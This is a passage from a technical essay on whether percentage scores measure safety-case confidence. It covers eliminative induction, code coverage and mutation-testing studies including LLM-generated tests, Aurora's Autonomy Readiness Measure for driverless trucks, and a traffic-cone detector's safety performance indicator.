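The Software Engineering Institute group kept Cohen's notation but dropped the requirements that the tests be ordered and that each include the earlier ones. The group also adds scores together. In the 2012 report, the claim about the four blocks has eight defeaters. Four are possible errors in the blocks, and the test removes three of these. One concerns the reasoning, and a proof removes it. The last three concern the test itself, and the engineers have removed none. The total is 4/8, in the notation the group used at the time.

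One of the unresolved doubts is that the method for judging whether the test succeeded may be wrong. If it is, the successful run proves nothing and the three doubts about the blocks come back. The total counts those three doubts as fully removed, even though nobody has resolved the doubt their removal depends on.

### Whether the count could still be useful

Graydon requires only that defeaters have an order of importance and that the score reflects it; engineers can examine them in any order. Without such an order, a weaker argument could get a higher score than a stronger one. Graydon also concludes that the score cannot show whether an arbitrary argument meets a threshold. A rule that 90% of assumptions must have a monitor would have the same problem.

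Graydon found no empirical support for the idea that most defeaters are similar enough in importance for the count to work, but allows that they might be. To show that the count is useful, researchers would have to identify a benefit, show that the count provides it, and show that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a higher score goes with a weaker argument. Graydon knew of no study that had attempted either of the last two steps. A worked example like the keypad is not enough because, as Graydon and Holloway point out in their review of confidence techniques, one plausible result does not show that a method is reliable in general.

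Graydon recommends that researchers give the count a new name, so that nobody confuses it with Cohen's ranks, and tell readers that its validity has not been established empirically. Ten years later, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) still describes the usefulness of Baconian probabilities as "uncertain" and cites Graydon's objections. Diemert's dissertation also shows how easy the notation is to misread, because at one point it defines *i* as the number of doubts that remain. On that definition, the keypad would have four open doubts instead of two.

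Some comparisons are still valid. If the engineers remove one of the keypad's two open doubts and the other five stay as they are, 5|6 is better than 4|6 however important each doubt is. Graydon gives a similar interpretation of the work of David Schum, who applied Cohen's ideas to witnesses in court. Schum asks whether witnesses are truthful, whether they believed what their senses told them, and whether their senses were accurate. If one witness does at least as well as another on all three, the first witness's testimony is at least as credible. The method does not rank two witnesses if one is more truthful but has worse eyesight.

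The same goes for monitors. Adding one to an unchanged argument cannot reduce the coverage, but replacing one with another can reduce it, even though the number of monitors stays the same.

### Reporting the doubts that remain

In a 2015 report that Graydon quotes, the group advises focusing on the number of uneliminated doubts because it represents the work still to be done. I think this is good advice except for its focus on the number. The joined-up program had three or seven remaining doubts depending on how the engineers argued, and the keypad would have had none if nobody had considered user errors. A manufacturer can't do much if it knows only that two doubts remain, but if it knows that the trial users may have been atypical, it can run another trial with different users.

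The little evidence from practice also supports describing the doubts rather than counting them. Diemert, who has prepared and reviewed many safety cases in industry, reports that in at least one case the nature of the doubts delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification after years of using Bayesian networks, which calculate confidence from probabilities. The company calls the new method "still not quantitative" but says it appears to make the safety case more honest. Both accounts come from people describing their own work, so they are weak evidence that the method improves safety, but they do suggest that engineers can use it without the score.

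A list of the remaining doubts still needs to show how important each one is. According to Diemert, Bloomfield and Rushby grade these doubts by criticality and suggest accepting only those in the lower grades.

### A list of unmonitored assumptions

For the York object detector, this advice would mean replacing the 43% with a list of the four unmonitored leaves, including the one about the machine-learning model. Splitting the monitored leaf about the test platform into five raised the percentage to 64%, but it would leave this list unchanged. Splitting the leaf about the model into five would lengthen the list from four entries to eight, so the list's length is no better a score than the percentage. But a reader would see that five of the eight entries concern the same model.

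Engineers can have excellent evidence for a leaf that nobody monitors, so they should keep track of both open doubts and unmonitored assumptions. Before releasing the keypad, the engineers confirmed that the experts had reviewed the current design. If the manufacturer later changes the markings, that doubt returns and the score should fall to 3|6, but nobody will know unless design changes trigger a check of the safety case. Suppose the engineers also released the device without knowing whether the trial users were typical. Records of corrected entries in hospitals could help settle that question. Engineers should probably deal first with leaves that have both an open doubt and no monitor.

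The list would omit leaves with poor monitors, such as the one that relies on bug reports. In eliminative argumentation, one can address this problem by also looking for defeaters of the monitor, such as the possibility that drivers and engineers fail to notice the bug. The leaf could then stay on the list until someone had answered that doubt.

The list may also be very long, since safety arguments can have thousands of elements, according to Diemert. Engineers would have to sort it by criticality, and once they had sorted all the leaves, they could calculate a score closer to Cohen's. They would start with the most critical leaf and count the monitored leaves until they reached one without a monitor. With the fictitious weights from the object detector, the most critical leaf is the one about the model, which has no monitor, so the score is 0|7 even though three leaves have monitors. To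 raise it, the engineers would have to monitor the model first.

This score requires an order but no exact weights. The two imaginary engineers who disagreed about the weights both put the model first, so they would agree on 0|7. But even a nearly useless monitor on the model would raise the score, and two companies with different arguments could not compare their results.

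## Software test coverage: experiments on whether a percentage predicts detection

Graydon knew of no study that had weighed the benefits of counting eliminated doubts against the harm. Software engineers have far more evidence about a similar percentage, code coverage, which is the share of a program that its tests execute. Many engineers use it to judge how well the tests would find faults. Researchers can check that judgment by putting faults into a program and running the tests, which is much harder to do with a safety case.

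### What coverage counts

Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the percentage of decision outcomes that they exercise. Suppose a program's only instruction is "if the light is red, stop". A single test with a red light executes every statement, so statement coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because no test uses a green light.

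NASA's *SWE-189*, a handbook page on code coverage, recommends 100% statement and branch coverage for the agency's two strictest classes of software. A team that falls short has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, the code may be useless, or it may run only in some other configuration. NASA also warns that a test can execute code without testing it in every situation.

A test can execute a faulty line and still miss the fault:

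```
def can_stop(distance, needed):
    return distance < needed    # wrong: should be >
def test_can_stop(): can_stop(50, 30)
```

The function `can_stop` should return whether a car has more road ahead than it needs to stop. With 50 meters of road and a stopping distance of 30, it wrongly returns false. The test runs the faulty line but passes because it doesn't check the result. Adding `assert can_stop(50, 30)` would make the test fail and expose the fault, but statement coverage is 100% with or without the assertion.

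An SPI can be just as useless. In the pedestrian argument, leaf 3 is the assumption that the sensors fail independently, and its metric is how often two sensors miss the same object. Suppose the car has only two sensors and logs only objects that at least one of them detects. An object that both miss never enters the log. The metric therefore stays at zero however often the sensors fail together, but leaf 3 still counts as monitored.

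### Planting faults

Mutation testing measures whether tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant or a reversed comparison. A test "kills" a mutant by failing on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed by at least one test. For example, changing `>` to `<` in a correct version of `can_stop` would create a mutant that the test with the assertion would kill but the test without it would not.

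Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops when the counter equals 10. If a mutant changes the condition to "10 or more", the loop stops at the same point.

Mutants are artificial faults that seem to be reasonable substitutes for real ones. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), a study of Google's mutation testing system, provides strong evidence that tests that detect the system's mutants would also detect real faults.

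### The 2014 experiment

Inozemtseva and Holmes used five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines, each with between 628 and 7,947 tests written by its developers. From each program's tests, they drew 1,000 random suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, up to 3,000 tests where the program had enough, for a total of 31,000 suites.

They calculated two mutation scores for each suite. The raw score is the share of all killable mutants that the suite killed. The normalized score includes only the mutants in code that the suite executed. Suppose suite A executes half the program and kills 80% of the mutants there, while suite B executes 60% and kills 70%. If the mutants are spread evenly, the raw scores are

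A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

B: 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%

B kills slightly more mutants in total, but A does a better job of checking the code it runs.

Weighted coverage has the same form when all leaves have equal weight. It is the share of leaves with an SPI multiplied by the average detection power of those SPIs. Counted coverage leaves out detection power. The normalized score is therefore more relevant here, because it shows whether suites that execute more code also check that code better.

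The researchers measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which compares suites in pairs. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always has the higher mutation score, and 0 if that happens in only half the pairs. A value of 0.80 means that it happens in 90% of them. These are the results for statement coverage with suites of all sizes together:

| Program | τ with normalized score | τ with raw score |
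|---|---|---|
| Apache POI (office documents) | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Closure (JavaScript compiler) | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| HSQLDB (database) | −0.35 | 0.81 |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Joda Time (dates and times) | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Apart from HSQLDB's normalized score, these figures show coverage correlating well with mutation score, but they mix suites of 3 tests with suites of 1,000 or more. A larger suite executes more code and also kills more mutants, so coverage and mutation score rise together. The correlation does not show whether coverage adds any information beyond the number of tests. Similarly, a company would probably have higher counted coverage and detect more failures with 100 SPIs than with five, but that would not make the percentage a better guide than the number of SPIs.

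The researchers therefore compared suites of the same size. For Joda Time, τ fell from 0.80–0.85 to roughly zero. The same happened with Closure's normalized score. The correlation stayed highest for Apache POI, where τ for the raw score fell from 0.94 to 0.46–0.85, depending on the comparison. In general, the correlation was low (under 0.4) for the normalized score and moderate (0.4 to 0.7) for the raw score. The raw score correlates more strongly because no suite can kill a mutant in code it never runs, so the score partly reflects coverage itself.

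Stricter definitions of coverage did not predict detection any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes also tried branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which resembles a measure US aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software. Both ranked the suites in nearly the same order as statement coverage did. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding poorly tested parts of a program but should not be a quality target.

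The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers assumed that no test could kill a mutant that the developers' full set of tests had missed, so they excluded 35% of Apache POI's mutants, some of which probably exposed real gaps in the testing. The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, the only range where some earlier studies had found a relationship.

### Evidence in favor of coverage

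Eight of the twelve earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed had found that at least one type of coverage was related to fault detection independently of suite size. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce studied many open-source projects in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They used each project's actual test suite because, they reasoned, developers seldom choose between suites and usually want to evaluate the one they have. Across projects, statement coverage was the best predictor of the mutation score.

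Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), they and their co-authors argue that drawing random suites of a fixed size is a misleading way to study coverage. Developers write a test to try a new feature or expose a bug, and the number of tests is a by-product. That number is also a poor measure of effort, since a developer can merge many tests into one or split one into many. It therefore depends on granularity, as the number of leaves does.

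Holding suite size fixed can also hide a real effect of coverage. Suppose larger suites find more faults because they execute more code, and every suite of 30 tests has the same coverage. Coverage could not correlate with fault detection among those suites, even though it explains why larger suites find more faults. In practice, coverage varies among suites of equal size, but less than it does across all suites. The low correlations from 2014 therefore do not prove that executing more code is useless.

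Chen and colleagues tried another design with 231 real faults in Java programs. For each fault, they went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it executed something new. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by the mutants they killed was no better at this stage, but once coverage could go no higher, adding tests that killed more mutants improved detection further.

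The same study contains good evidence against using coverage as a grade. When the researchers cut a fault-detecting suite down to a smaller one with the same coverage, it often lost the tests that exposed the fault. Most suites still detected the fault when the researchers instead made sure the smaller suite killed the same mutants as the original.

These results are consistent with each other if coverage is better for choosing the next test than for grading the finished suite. Code that no test executes is a sensible place to look for a missing test, just as an unmonitored leaf is a sensible place to consider an SPI, but full coverage is not a reason to stop looking for gaps.

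Studies of actual defects offer less support for using coverage as a grade. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes work by Kochhar and colleagues, who found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another. Across projects, though, they found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs after release. *On the Relation Between Unit Testing and Code Quality* (2019) reports a correlation of −0.17 between statement coverage and defects over 680 data points, so coverage accounted for about 3% of the variation. These correlations can understate the value of testing, since teams may test most heavily where they expect the most bugs.

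### Tests written by AI

AI systems now write many tests, and the coverage of those tests is often too high to distinguish good suites from weaker ones. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) generated 4,000 suites by combining ten model configurations with four prompts. Among the suites that ran, median line coverage was 100% for every combination, while average mutation scores ranged from 84% to 96%. The comparison is rough because different models produced working suites for different programs.

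Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, describe a real case like the three-line example. They asked GPT-5.4 to write tests for a function that processes incoming mail, then replaced the whole function with an instruction to return zero. The tests still passed because the model had chosen a situation in which the function should return zero and leave the mailbox unchanged. A better test would have given the function unread messages and checked that it marked them as read.

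Weak tests may also be concentrated in particular places. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for complex Java functions. Where a function could receive a negative number, the working tests tried one only 23.8% of the time. The tests scored 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they checked error-handling code. An average over the whole program can hide such gaps, which is a serious problem if the rare situations are the dangerous ones.

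More recent coding agents nevertheless beat human programmers on both coverage and fault detection. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. The researchers also replaced every function with a stub that did nothing useful, to see how many tests would still pass.

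| Author of the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Tests that pass on stubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% |
| Cursor (Grok 4.6) | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% |
| Human programmers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% |

The four authors ranked in the same order on coverage and mutation score, so the percentage indicated fairly well who wrote the better tests overall. But it was a poor guide to how many tests were worthless, since Codex had the lowest coverage of the agents but also the smallest share of tests that passed on stubs. The agents' lead over humans shrank on larger projects, where Codex did about as well as the human programmers.

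In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 11 models to generate 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods that had once contained real bugs. When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, models whose tests had higher average branch coverage also detected more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Fixing suite size at five or ten tests made little difference. But among suites from a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. A manager could therefore use coverage to choose between models, but not to choose among one model's suites.

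When the models wrote tests from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. In one case, a function for comparing two pieces of text had a bug that made it return false when the same text was stored in two different formats. The model treated this as intended and wrote a test that required the function to return false. Unlike the test for `can_stop`, this test checked the function's result, but against the wrong expected value.

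Engineers could make the same mistake with an SPI if they based its threshold on how their cars already behave. Suppose the cars have always passed too close to pedestrians, and the team sets the limit just above the usual rate of buffer violations. The SPI would detect a rise in that rate but not the original problem.

### How far the comparison goes

Code coverage counts statements or branches in the program, so two engineers who use the same tool on the same code get the same denominator, and they can't change it without rewriting the program. Someone writing a safety case can change the denominator just by splitting a leaf. Code coverage doesn't have this problem, yet in many comparisons it still predicts detection poorly.

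Counted coverage does have the one advantage of leaving out metrics that nobody compares with a threshold, whereas code coverage includes lines run by tests that check nothing. The average SPI may therefore reveal failures better than the average executed line, and the correlation values from software do not carry over to safety cases.

Tests and SPIs also differ in timing. Engineers run most tests before release, on inputs they choose, and can repeat them, whereas an SPI can detect a claim's failure only once it happens in service. Engineers cannot safely make a car's sensors fail in traffic to check the SPI, but they could do something like mutation testing with recorded data. They could delete some pedestrians from both sensors' records and check whether the SPI for leaf 3 raises an alarm. With the two-sensor log described earlier, it would not, and the team would learn that the leaf counted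 as monitored even though its SPI missed this failure. The share of planted failures that set off an alarm would be a rough estimate of detection power, but only for the kinds of failure that someone had thought to plant.

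## Aurora's driverless trucks: a published percentage for a safety case

Researchers can test how informative a program's coverage percentage is by planting faults in the program, but outsiders can't check a safety case this way. Companies also rarely publish a percentage for a safety case. Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops self-driving trucks, published one for two years. Its Autonomy Readiness Measure (ARM) tracked the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. The figure rose from 44% in March 2023 to 100% in April 2025, when the trucks began to carry freight without a driver.

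ARM measures how much of the evidence Aurora had completed before launch, not how much of the safety case the company monitors on the road. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) treats SPIs separately, as a source of feedback and early warning once trucks are running. A safety case with an ARM of 100% could have an SPI on every leaf or on very few. But like counted coverage, ARM reduces hundreds of claims to one percentage, and Aurora's letters to shareholders are a rare record of how such a percentage changes in practice.

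### Claims, closing rules and weights

The top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is safe when everything works, it is safe when something fails, the company finds and fixes safety problems, the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora (2023) published the top four levels of the argument but not the leaves.

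Aurora picks the claims that apply to each use of its trucks. According to Aurora (2022), about 200 applied to driving with a human operator on board and almost 500 to driving without one.

Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* describes how the company closes a claim. A team writes a "definition of done", which states what evidence would satisfy the claim. Teams then gather the evidence, such as simulation results, performance on the road or proof of backup hardware. The safety case leads assess it, can ask for more, and close the claim once the evidence meets the definition. Senior leaders review the evidence again before they decide whether to launch.

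Writing the definition first is a sensible precaution, because weakening it later to fit the evidence is then harder. But the definitions are not public either, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

Aurora's *First Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) calls ARM "a weighted measure of completeness across all claims" and adds that it reflects the percentage of work needed to reach the next milestone. The weights therefore seem to represent effort, whereas those in the weighted coverage formula represent risk. The letters neither list the weights nor explain how Aurora chose them.

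Aurora's shareholder letters allow a rough estimate of how much some claims count toward the percentage. In its *Third Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023), Aurora reported that only three claims about the truck itself would remain to be closed between that milestone and launch. In its *Fourth Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2024), it said it had estimated early on that the truck claims left at that stage would make up about 5% of the measure. If the three claims made up the full 5%, each was worth about 1.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.2 across 500 claims. This is guesswork, since the 5% was a rough estimate and Aurora may have changed the list of claims in between.

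Aurora's *Second Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Aurora's safety management system. Edge Case, a safety consultancy, reviewed the structure of the safety case and a sample of its claims. These reviews may be good reasons to trust Aurora's process, but they don't let a reader recalculate ARM.

### From 44% to 100%

Aurora originally planned two milestones. The first, Aurora Driver Ready, required a complete safety case for the self-driving system. The second, commercial launch, required one for the truck as well. In May 2023 the company expected to reach the first by the end of that year and the second by the end of 2024, and its *Second Quarter 2023 Shareholder Letter* (2023) kept both dates.

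That November, Aurora moved Driver Ready to around the end of March 2024 because a small number of software claims needed more time. In February 2024 it merged the two milestones to close the last claims on the truck model it would launch. The launch date stayed the same through Aurora's *First Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024) and the next letter, which gave no ARM figure. Aurora postponed the launch to April 2025 in its *Third Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2024), confirmed the new date in its *Fourth Quarter 2024 Shareholder Letter* (2025), and announced the launch in its *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025).

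| Date of the figure | ARM | Points gained per month since the last figure | Launch date given in that letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2023 | 44% | | End of 2024 |
| June 30, 2023 | 65% | 7.0 | End of 2024 |
| September 30, 2023 | 84% | 6.3 | End of 2024 |
| Mid-January 2024 | 93% | 2.6 | End of 2024 |
| Mid-April 2024 | 95% | 0.7 | End of 2024 |
| July 2024 | None given | | End of 2024 |
| End of October 2024 | 97% | 0.3 | April 2025 |
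| End of January 2025 | 99% | 0.7 | April 2025 |
| April 2025 | 100% | About 0.4 | Launched April 27, 2025 |

The later monthly rates are rough because Aurora rounded ARM to whole percentages, but progress clearly slowed. Aurora gained 49 points in the nine and a half months to mid-January 2024 and then took about 15 months to gain the last 7, so progress per month fell by a factor of more than ten.

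The measure rose by 19 points in the third quarter of 2023, but the remaining 16 points took until April 2025. A shareholder who extrapolated from that quarter might have expected them by mid-December 2023. Aurora never made that forecast. It had said all along that it would launch at the end of 2024, and it missed that date by about four months, so its schedule was a much better guide to the launch than the percentage was.

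The last claims could have closed slowly without being especially difficult. Some of them depended on tests with a truck that Aurora's partners were still developing, and more work on the software would not have closed those sooner. Aurora had also moved some engineers to later projects in 2023 instead of adding people to the delayed software claims. If the weights measure work, a claim's weight need not match the time it took to close.

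### What was still open at 97%

In October 2024 Aurora gave three reasons for the delay. It still had to refine and validate some driving on surface streets, which it had scheduled late in its plan, and in some rarer kinds of construction zone. It also had to close a small number of truck claims about redundant systems. On a call with investors, chief executive Chris Urmson named the streets and the construction zones as the main obstacles, according to ABC News' *Autonomous truck company Aurora delays hauling freight without human drivers until April* (2024).

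This list is more informative than the 97% figure. A truck needs backup brakes, steering and power most when nobody on board can take over, and construction zones can confuse even human drivers. The open claims could easily have accounted for much more than 3% of the risk, though nobody outside Aurora can calculate their actual share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the claim about backup brakes takes 1% of the work but 20% of the risk depends on it. If it is the only open claim, ARM is 99% even though 20% of the risk still depends on an unproven claim. ARM could also be 99% with almost no risk outstanding, if the only open claim were about the format of incident reports.

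The same percentage can also stand for different unfinished work. When ARM reached 95% in April 2024, Aurora called this a significant achievement because about 95% of the measure related most directly to the self-driving system. But some of the truck claims had evidently closed before the software was done. Six months later Aurora was still working on how the system drove on surface streets, and it credited the later rise from 97% to 99% to closing software claims. Aurora's explanation could therefore have misled a reader into thinking that the system was nearly finished and only the truck remained.

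Counts of smaller tasks had the same limitation. On the October call, Aurora (2024) described the validation of its perception system as virtually complete, with more than 400 modes validated and six to go. That is over 98%, but the percentage doesn't show whether the last six were routine or the hardest of all.

ARM also depends on how much the safety case sets out to prove. A company that narrows the scope can drop claims, and the percentage may then rise without any new evidence. At launch, Aurora had validated its trucks for daytime driving in clear weather with two types of trailer. Night driving and rain were to follow in the second half of 2025. Starting with easier conditions is prudent, and Aurora had announced these limits in February. There is no sign that Aurora dropped claims to raise the percentage, but readers could not have detected it from the percentage if it had, and the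 letters do not include counts of open and closed claims at each date.

### Why 100% is different

Most of these problems disappear at 100%. Aurora has not published its formula, but a weighted average of completeness reaches 100% only if every claim is complete, whatever the weights are, as long as none is zero. Readers therefore need to know the weights to interpret 97%, but not to interpret 100%. With 500 equally weighted claims, 97% could mean that 15 claims are open. If the open claims were worth 1.5 percentage points each, it would mean that two are.

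Splitting a claim makes no difference at 100% either, because all the parts have to be complete. A rule that allows launch only at 100% therefore works like a checklist on which every box must be ticked. The percentage only shows progress until then and adds nothing to the launch decision.

In May 2023, Aurora told shareholders that its system would be ready to launch when the safety case for the route was closed. In October 2024, with ARM at 97% and two months left before the announced launch date, it postponed the launch. Under a rule that 95% was enough, it could have gone ahead. This is reasonable evidence that the requirement worked, although Aurora knew what was unfinished and might have postponed the launch without any such measure.

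Aurora used another percentage, its Autonomy Performance Indicator, to track how far trucks get without on-site help. It wanted about 90% of loads to need no such help by the launch. It never expected the indicator to reach 100%, because some problems, such as flat tires, will always need someone on site. A partial score is useful here, since each load that needs no help saves money whatever happens to the others. The claims in a safety case depend on each other much more, so excellent evidence about highway driving does not make up for brakes without a working backup.

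Still, the partial scores may have influenced at least one decision. With its ARM score at 97%, Aurora began to replace two human operators with one on some loads, and it cited its progress as a source of confidence. The change affected safety, though it did not break the launch rule because a human was still supervising the truck. A high percentage could make such a step look better supported than it is.

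A safety case can pass the gate at 100% with claims missing, because a claim that nobody wrote down never has to be closed. It can also pass on thin evidence if the definition of done is lenient. Aurora's own staff wrote the definitions, assessed the evidence and made the final decision. No regulator had to approve the result, because Texas required no further steps before launch. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) describes self-driving vehicle developers as essentially self-regulated for lack of federal rules.

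Publishing the measure did make Aurora somewhat more accountable. It described itself as the only company in its industry that reported progress this way. If it had launched at 97%, anyone who had read the letters would have known it had broken its own rule.

### After the launch

Regular driverless trips began on April 27, 2025, and by early May the trucks had driven more than 4,000 miles without a driver. On May 16, Urmson announced that a person would sit in the driver's seat again. The truck maker PACCAR had asked for this "because of certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform", Urmson wrote in Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations*. An observer had been riding in the back on some trips and moved to the front.

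Reports differ slightly on the observer's role. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. Aurora stated that the observer would not operate the truck and that its system would do all the driving, including pulling over in an emergency. The company was confident that the observer was not needed for safety, citing tests and analysis covering nearly 10,000 requirements.

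Some of the last claims to close were about the truck, and in early 2024 Aurora had written that its partnerships supported a launch on a platform approved by the truck maker and suppliers. Within weeks of the launch, the truck's maker wanted someone behind the wheel. This does not necessarily mean the 100% was wrong, but it does show that a closed safety case had not settled the matter for a partner who knew the vehicle well.

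But the request does not show that any claim was false. PACCAR may have had a stricter policy for prototype parts or worried about its own liability, and Aurora said it agreed out of respect for a long-time partner. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) noted that Urmson did not elaborate on the parts. Without knowing which parts they were and what the safety case claimed about them, outsiders cannot tell whether PACCAR had found a gap in the evidence or simply wanted a larger safety margin.

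In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora reported that its system had passed 250,000 driverless miles in January 2026, nearly three times the total in early October. That is useful experience but too little to establish a low rate of fatal crashes. American drivers of all vehicles have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even a system with several times that rate would probably have had none in 250,000 miles.

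Alongside its second-quarter 2026 results, Aurora (2026) announced second-generation hardware on a new driverless truck platform and said it could put hundreds of driverless trucks on the road that year. The 100% from April 2025 does not automatically apply to these trucks. It covered first-generation hardware on the launch trucks, on one route. Aurora's method calls for a newly tailored safety case for a new vehicle platform. Much of the old evidence may carry over, but the engineers still have to check which claims the new hardware affects.

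## A construction-cone detector: how much one indicator can miss

Aurora's measure combined hundreds of claims, none of which outsiders could examine closely. Herd and Heinemann's study of a simulated car, by contrast, concerns one claim with one SPI and spells out the rule behind it. Counted coverage would give the claim full credit, but the rule shows how many failures could still go unnoticed.

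### The claim and its SPI

The car has a function that recognizes highway construction zones, partly by detecting traffic cones. The detector is a version of YOLOv8, a program that finds objects in images. One claim in the safety argument concerns the detector's performance, and the evidence is a test in which it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Its recall, the share of real cones that it found, was therefore

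2,334 / (2,334 + 106) = 95.66%

The SPI checks the detector while the car drives through a simulation. The software counts a frame as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance of the car. It then adds up the violations in each window of ten frames.

The paper gives no value for the distance limit, but the choice matters. A car at 100 km/h covers 30 meters in about a second, so it needs to detect cones from much farther away if it has to change lanes. If the limit were 30 meters, a detector that found every cone within that distance and none beyond it would never violate the SPI.

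The threshold is also much looser than the test result. The detector missed about 4% of the cones in the test, but if ten cones are in view, it can miss four in every frame, a recall of only 60%, without a violation.

The SPI also doesn't measure which cones the detector misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, which follows objects between frames, loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses spread over a long drive might do no harm. If a detector missed the same one of four cones for 14 frames in a row, it would miss 25% of the cones in each frame, and the SPI would not trigger an alert.

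### Moving the threshold

A lower threshold would catch more of these failures but also raise more false alarms. Suppose again that ten cones are in view and that the detector misses each one independently. The table compares a healthy detector, whose recall matches the test result, with one whose recall has fallen to 80%.

| Share of cones missed that counts as a violation | Frames in violation, healthy detector | Frames in violation, degraded detector |
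|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 6.7% | 62% |
| 30% or more | 0.8% | 32% |
| 40% or more | 0.06% | 12% |
| 50% or more | 0.003% | 3.3% |

At a threshold of 20%, the SPI flags most of the degraded detector's frames, but it also flags one in 15 of the healthy detector's. Raising the threshold to 50% cuts false alarms to about one in 31,000 of the healthy detector's frames, but the SPI then misses 97% of the degraded detector's frames.

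The violation rate also depends on the number of cones in view. With only two cones, a single miss reaches the 50% threshold, so the healthy detector would violate the SPI in 8.5% of frames, compared with 0.003% with ten cones. These figures are only illustrative because they treat misses as independent, whereas a parked truck can hide several cones for many frames.

More data makes the choice easier. Over 10,000 frames with ten cones each, the degraded detector would violate the 50% threshold about 330 times, and the healthy one probably never would. Engineers could easily tell the two apart by setting a second threshold for the rate of violations across the fleet. But they would have to wait for the data, and the SPI would still not detect a failure that stays below 50% in every frame.

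### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Herd and Heinemann use the SPI to update their confidence in the claim. Their method is subjective logic, which distinguishes evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. If there are *r* observations in favor of a claim and *s* against it, then

belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

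*W* is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false, and a higher value makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence comes in. For the cone test, the denominator is 2,334 + 106 + 2 = 2,442, so belief is 0.9558, disbelief is 0.0434 and uncertainty is 0.0008. This uncertainty is tiny because it reflects only the number of cones. The researchers increased it to allow for doubts about the test data, such as whether the quality was good enough.

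The same formulas apply to each window of ten frames. A window without violations has a belief of 0.83 (10/12), a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With two violations, belief falls to 0.67 and disbelief rises to 0.17.

The software then updates the claim in two steps. It first pools the evidence from the window with the earlier evidence, which reduces the uncertainty. If the window contained violations, it also moves some of the belief to disbelief. Without the second step, adding eight good frames and two bad ones to the original test counts would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9551. Herd and Heinemann wanted confidence to drop immediately after a violation and grow only gradually when there are none, and they accept that this departs from the standard Bayesian calculation.

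In the simulation, confidence changed as intended. In one scene the detector got several cones wrong, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly. By the end of the scene, the researchers' opinion of the claim was more certain but less favorable than at the start. In another scene, without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night drive left some uncertainty because it provided little evidence. The paper's graphs of a few scenes are enough to show that the rule behaves as designed, but they don't establish that a belief of 0.9, say, corresponds to any particular risk on the road.

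The rule is also flawed because it counts a frame as a success when no cones are within the distance limit, since the software then sets the share missed to zero. Ten frames of empty road therefore produce a belief of 0.83, the same as if the detector had found every cone in ten busy frames. Confidence in the cone detector would keep rising even if the car never came near a construction zone.

Leaving out the empty frames would fix this. If only two frames in a window contained cones and the detector passed in both, belief and uncertainty would each be 0.5. Ten consecutive frames may still provide less evidence than the formula implies, because they mostly show the same cones from slightly different positions. Herd and Heinemann assume separate windows are independent and plan to relax that assumption.

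### Measuring misses without the right answers

The SPI can count missed cones because the simulator stores the position of every cone. A car on a real road lacks this information, so engineers need a substitute for it.

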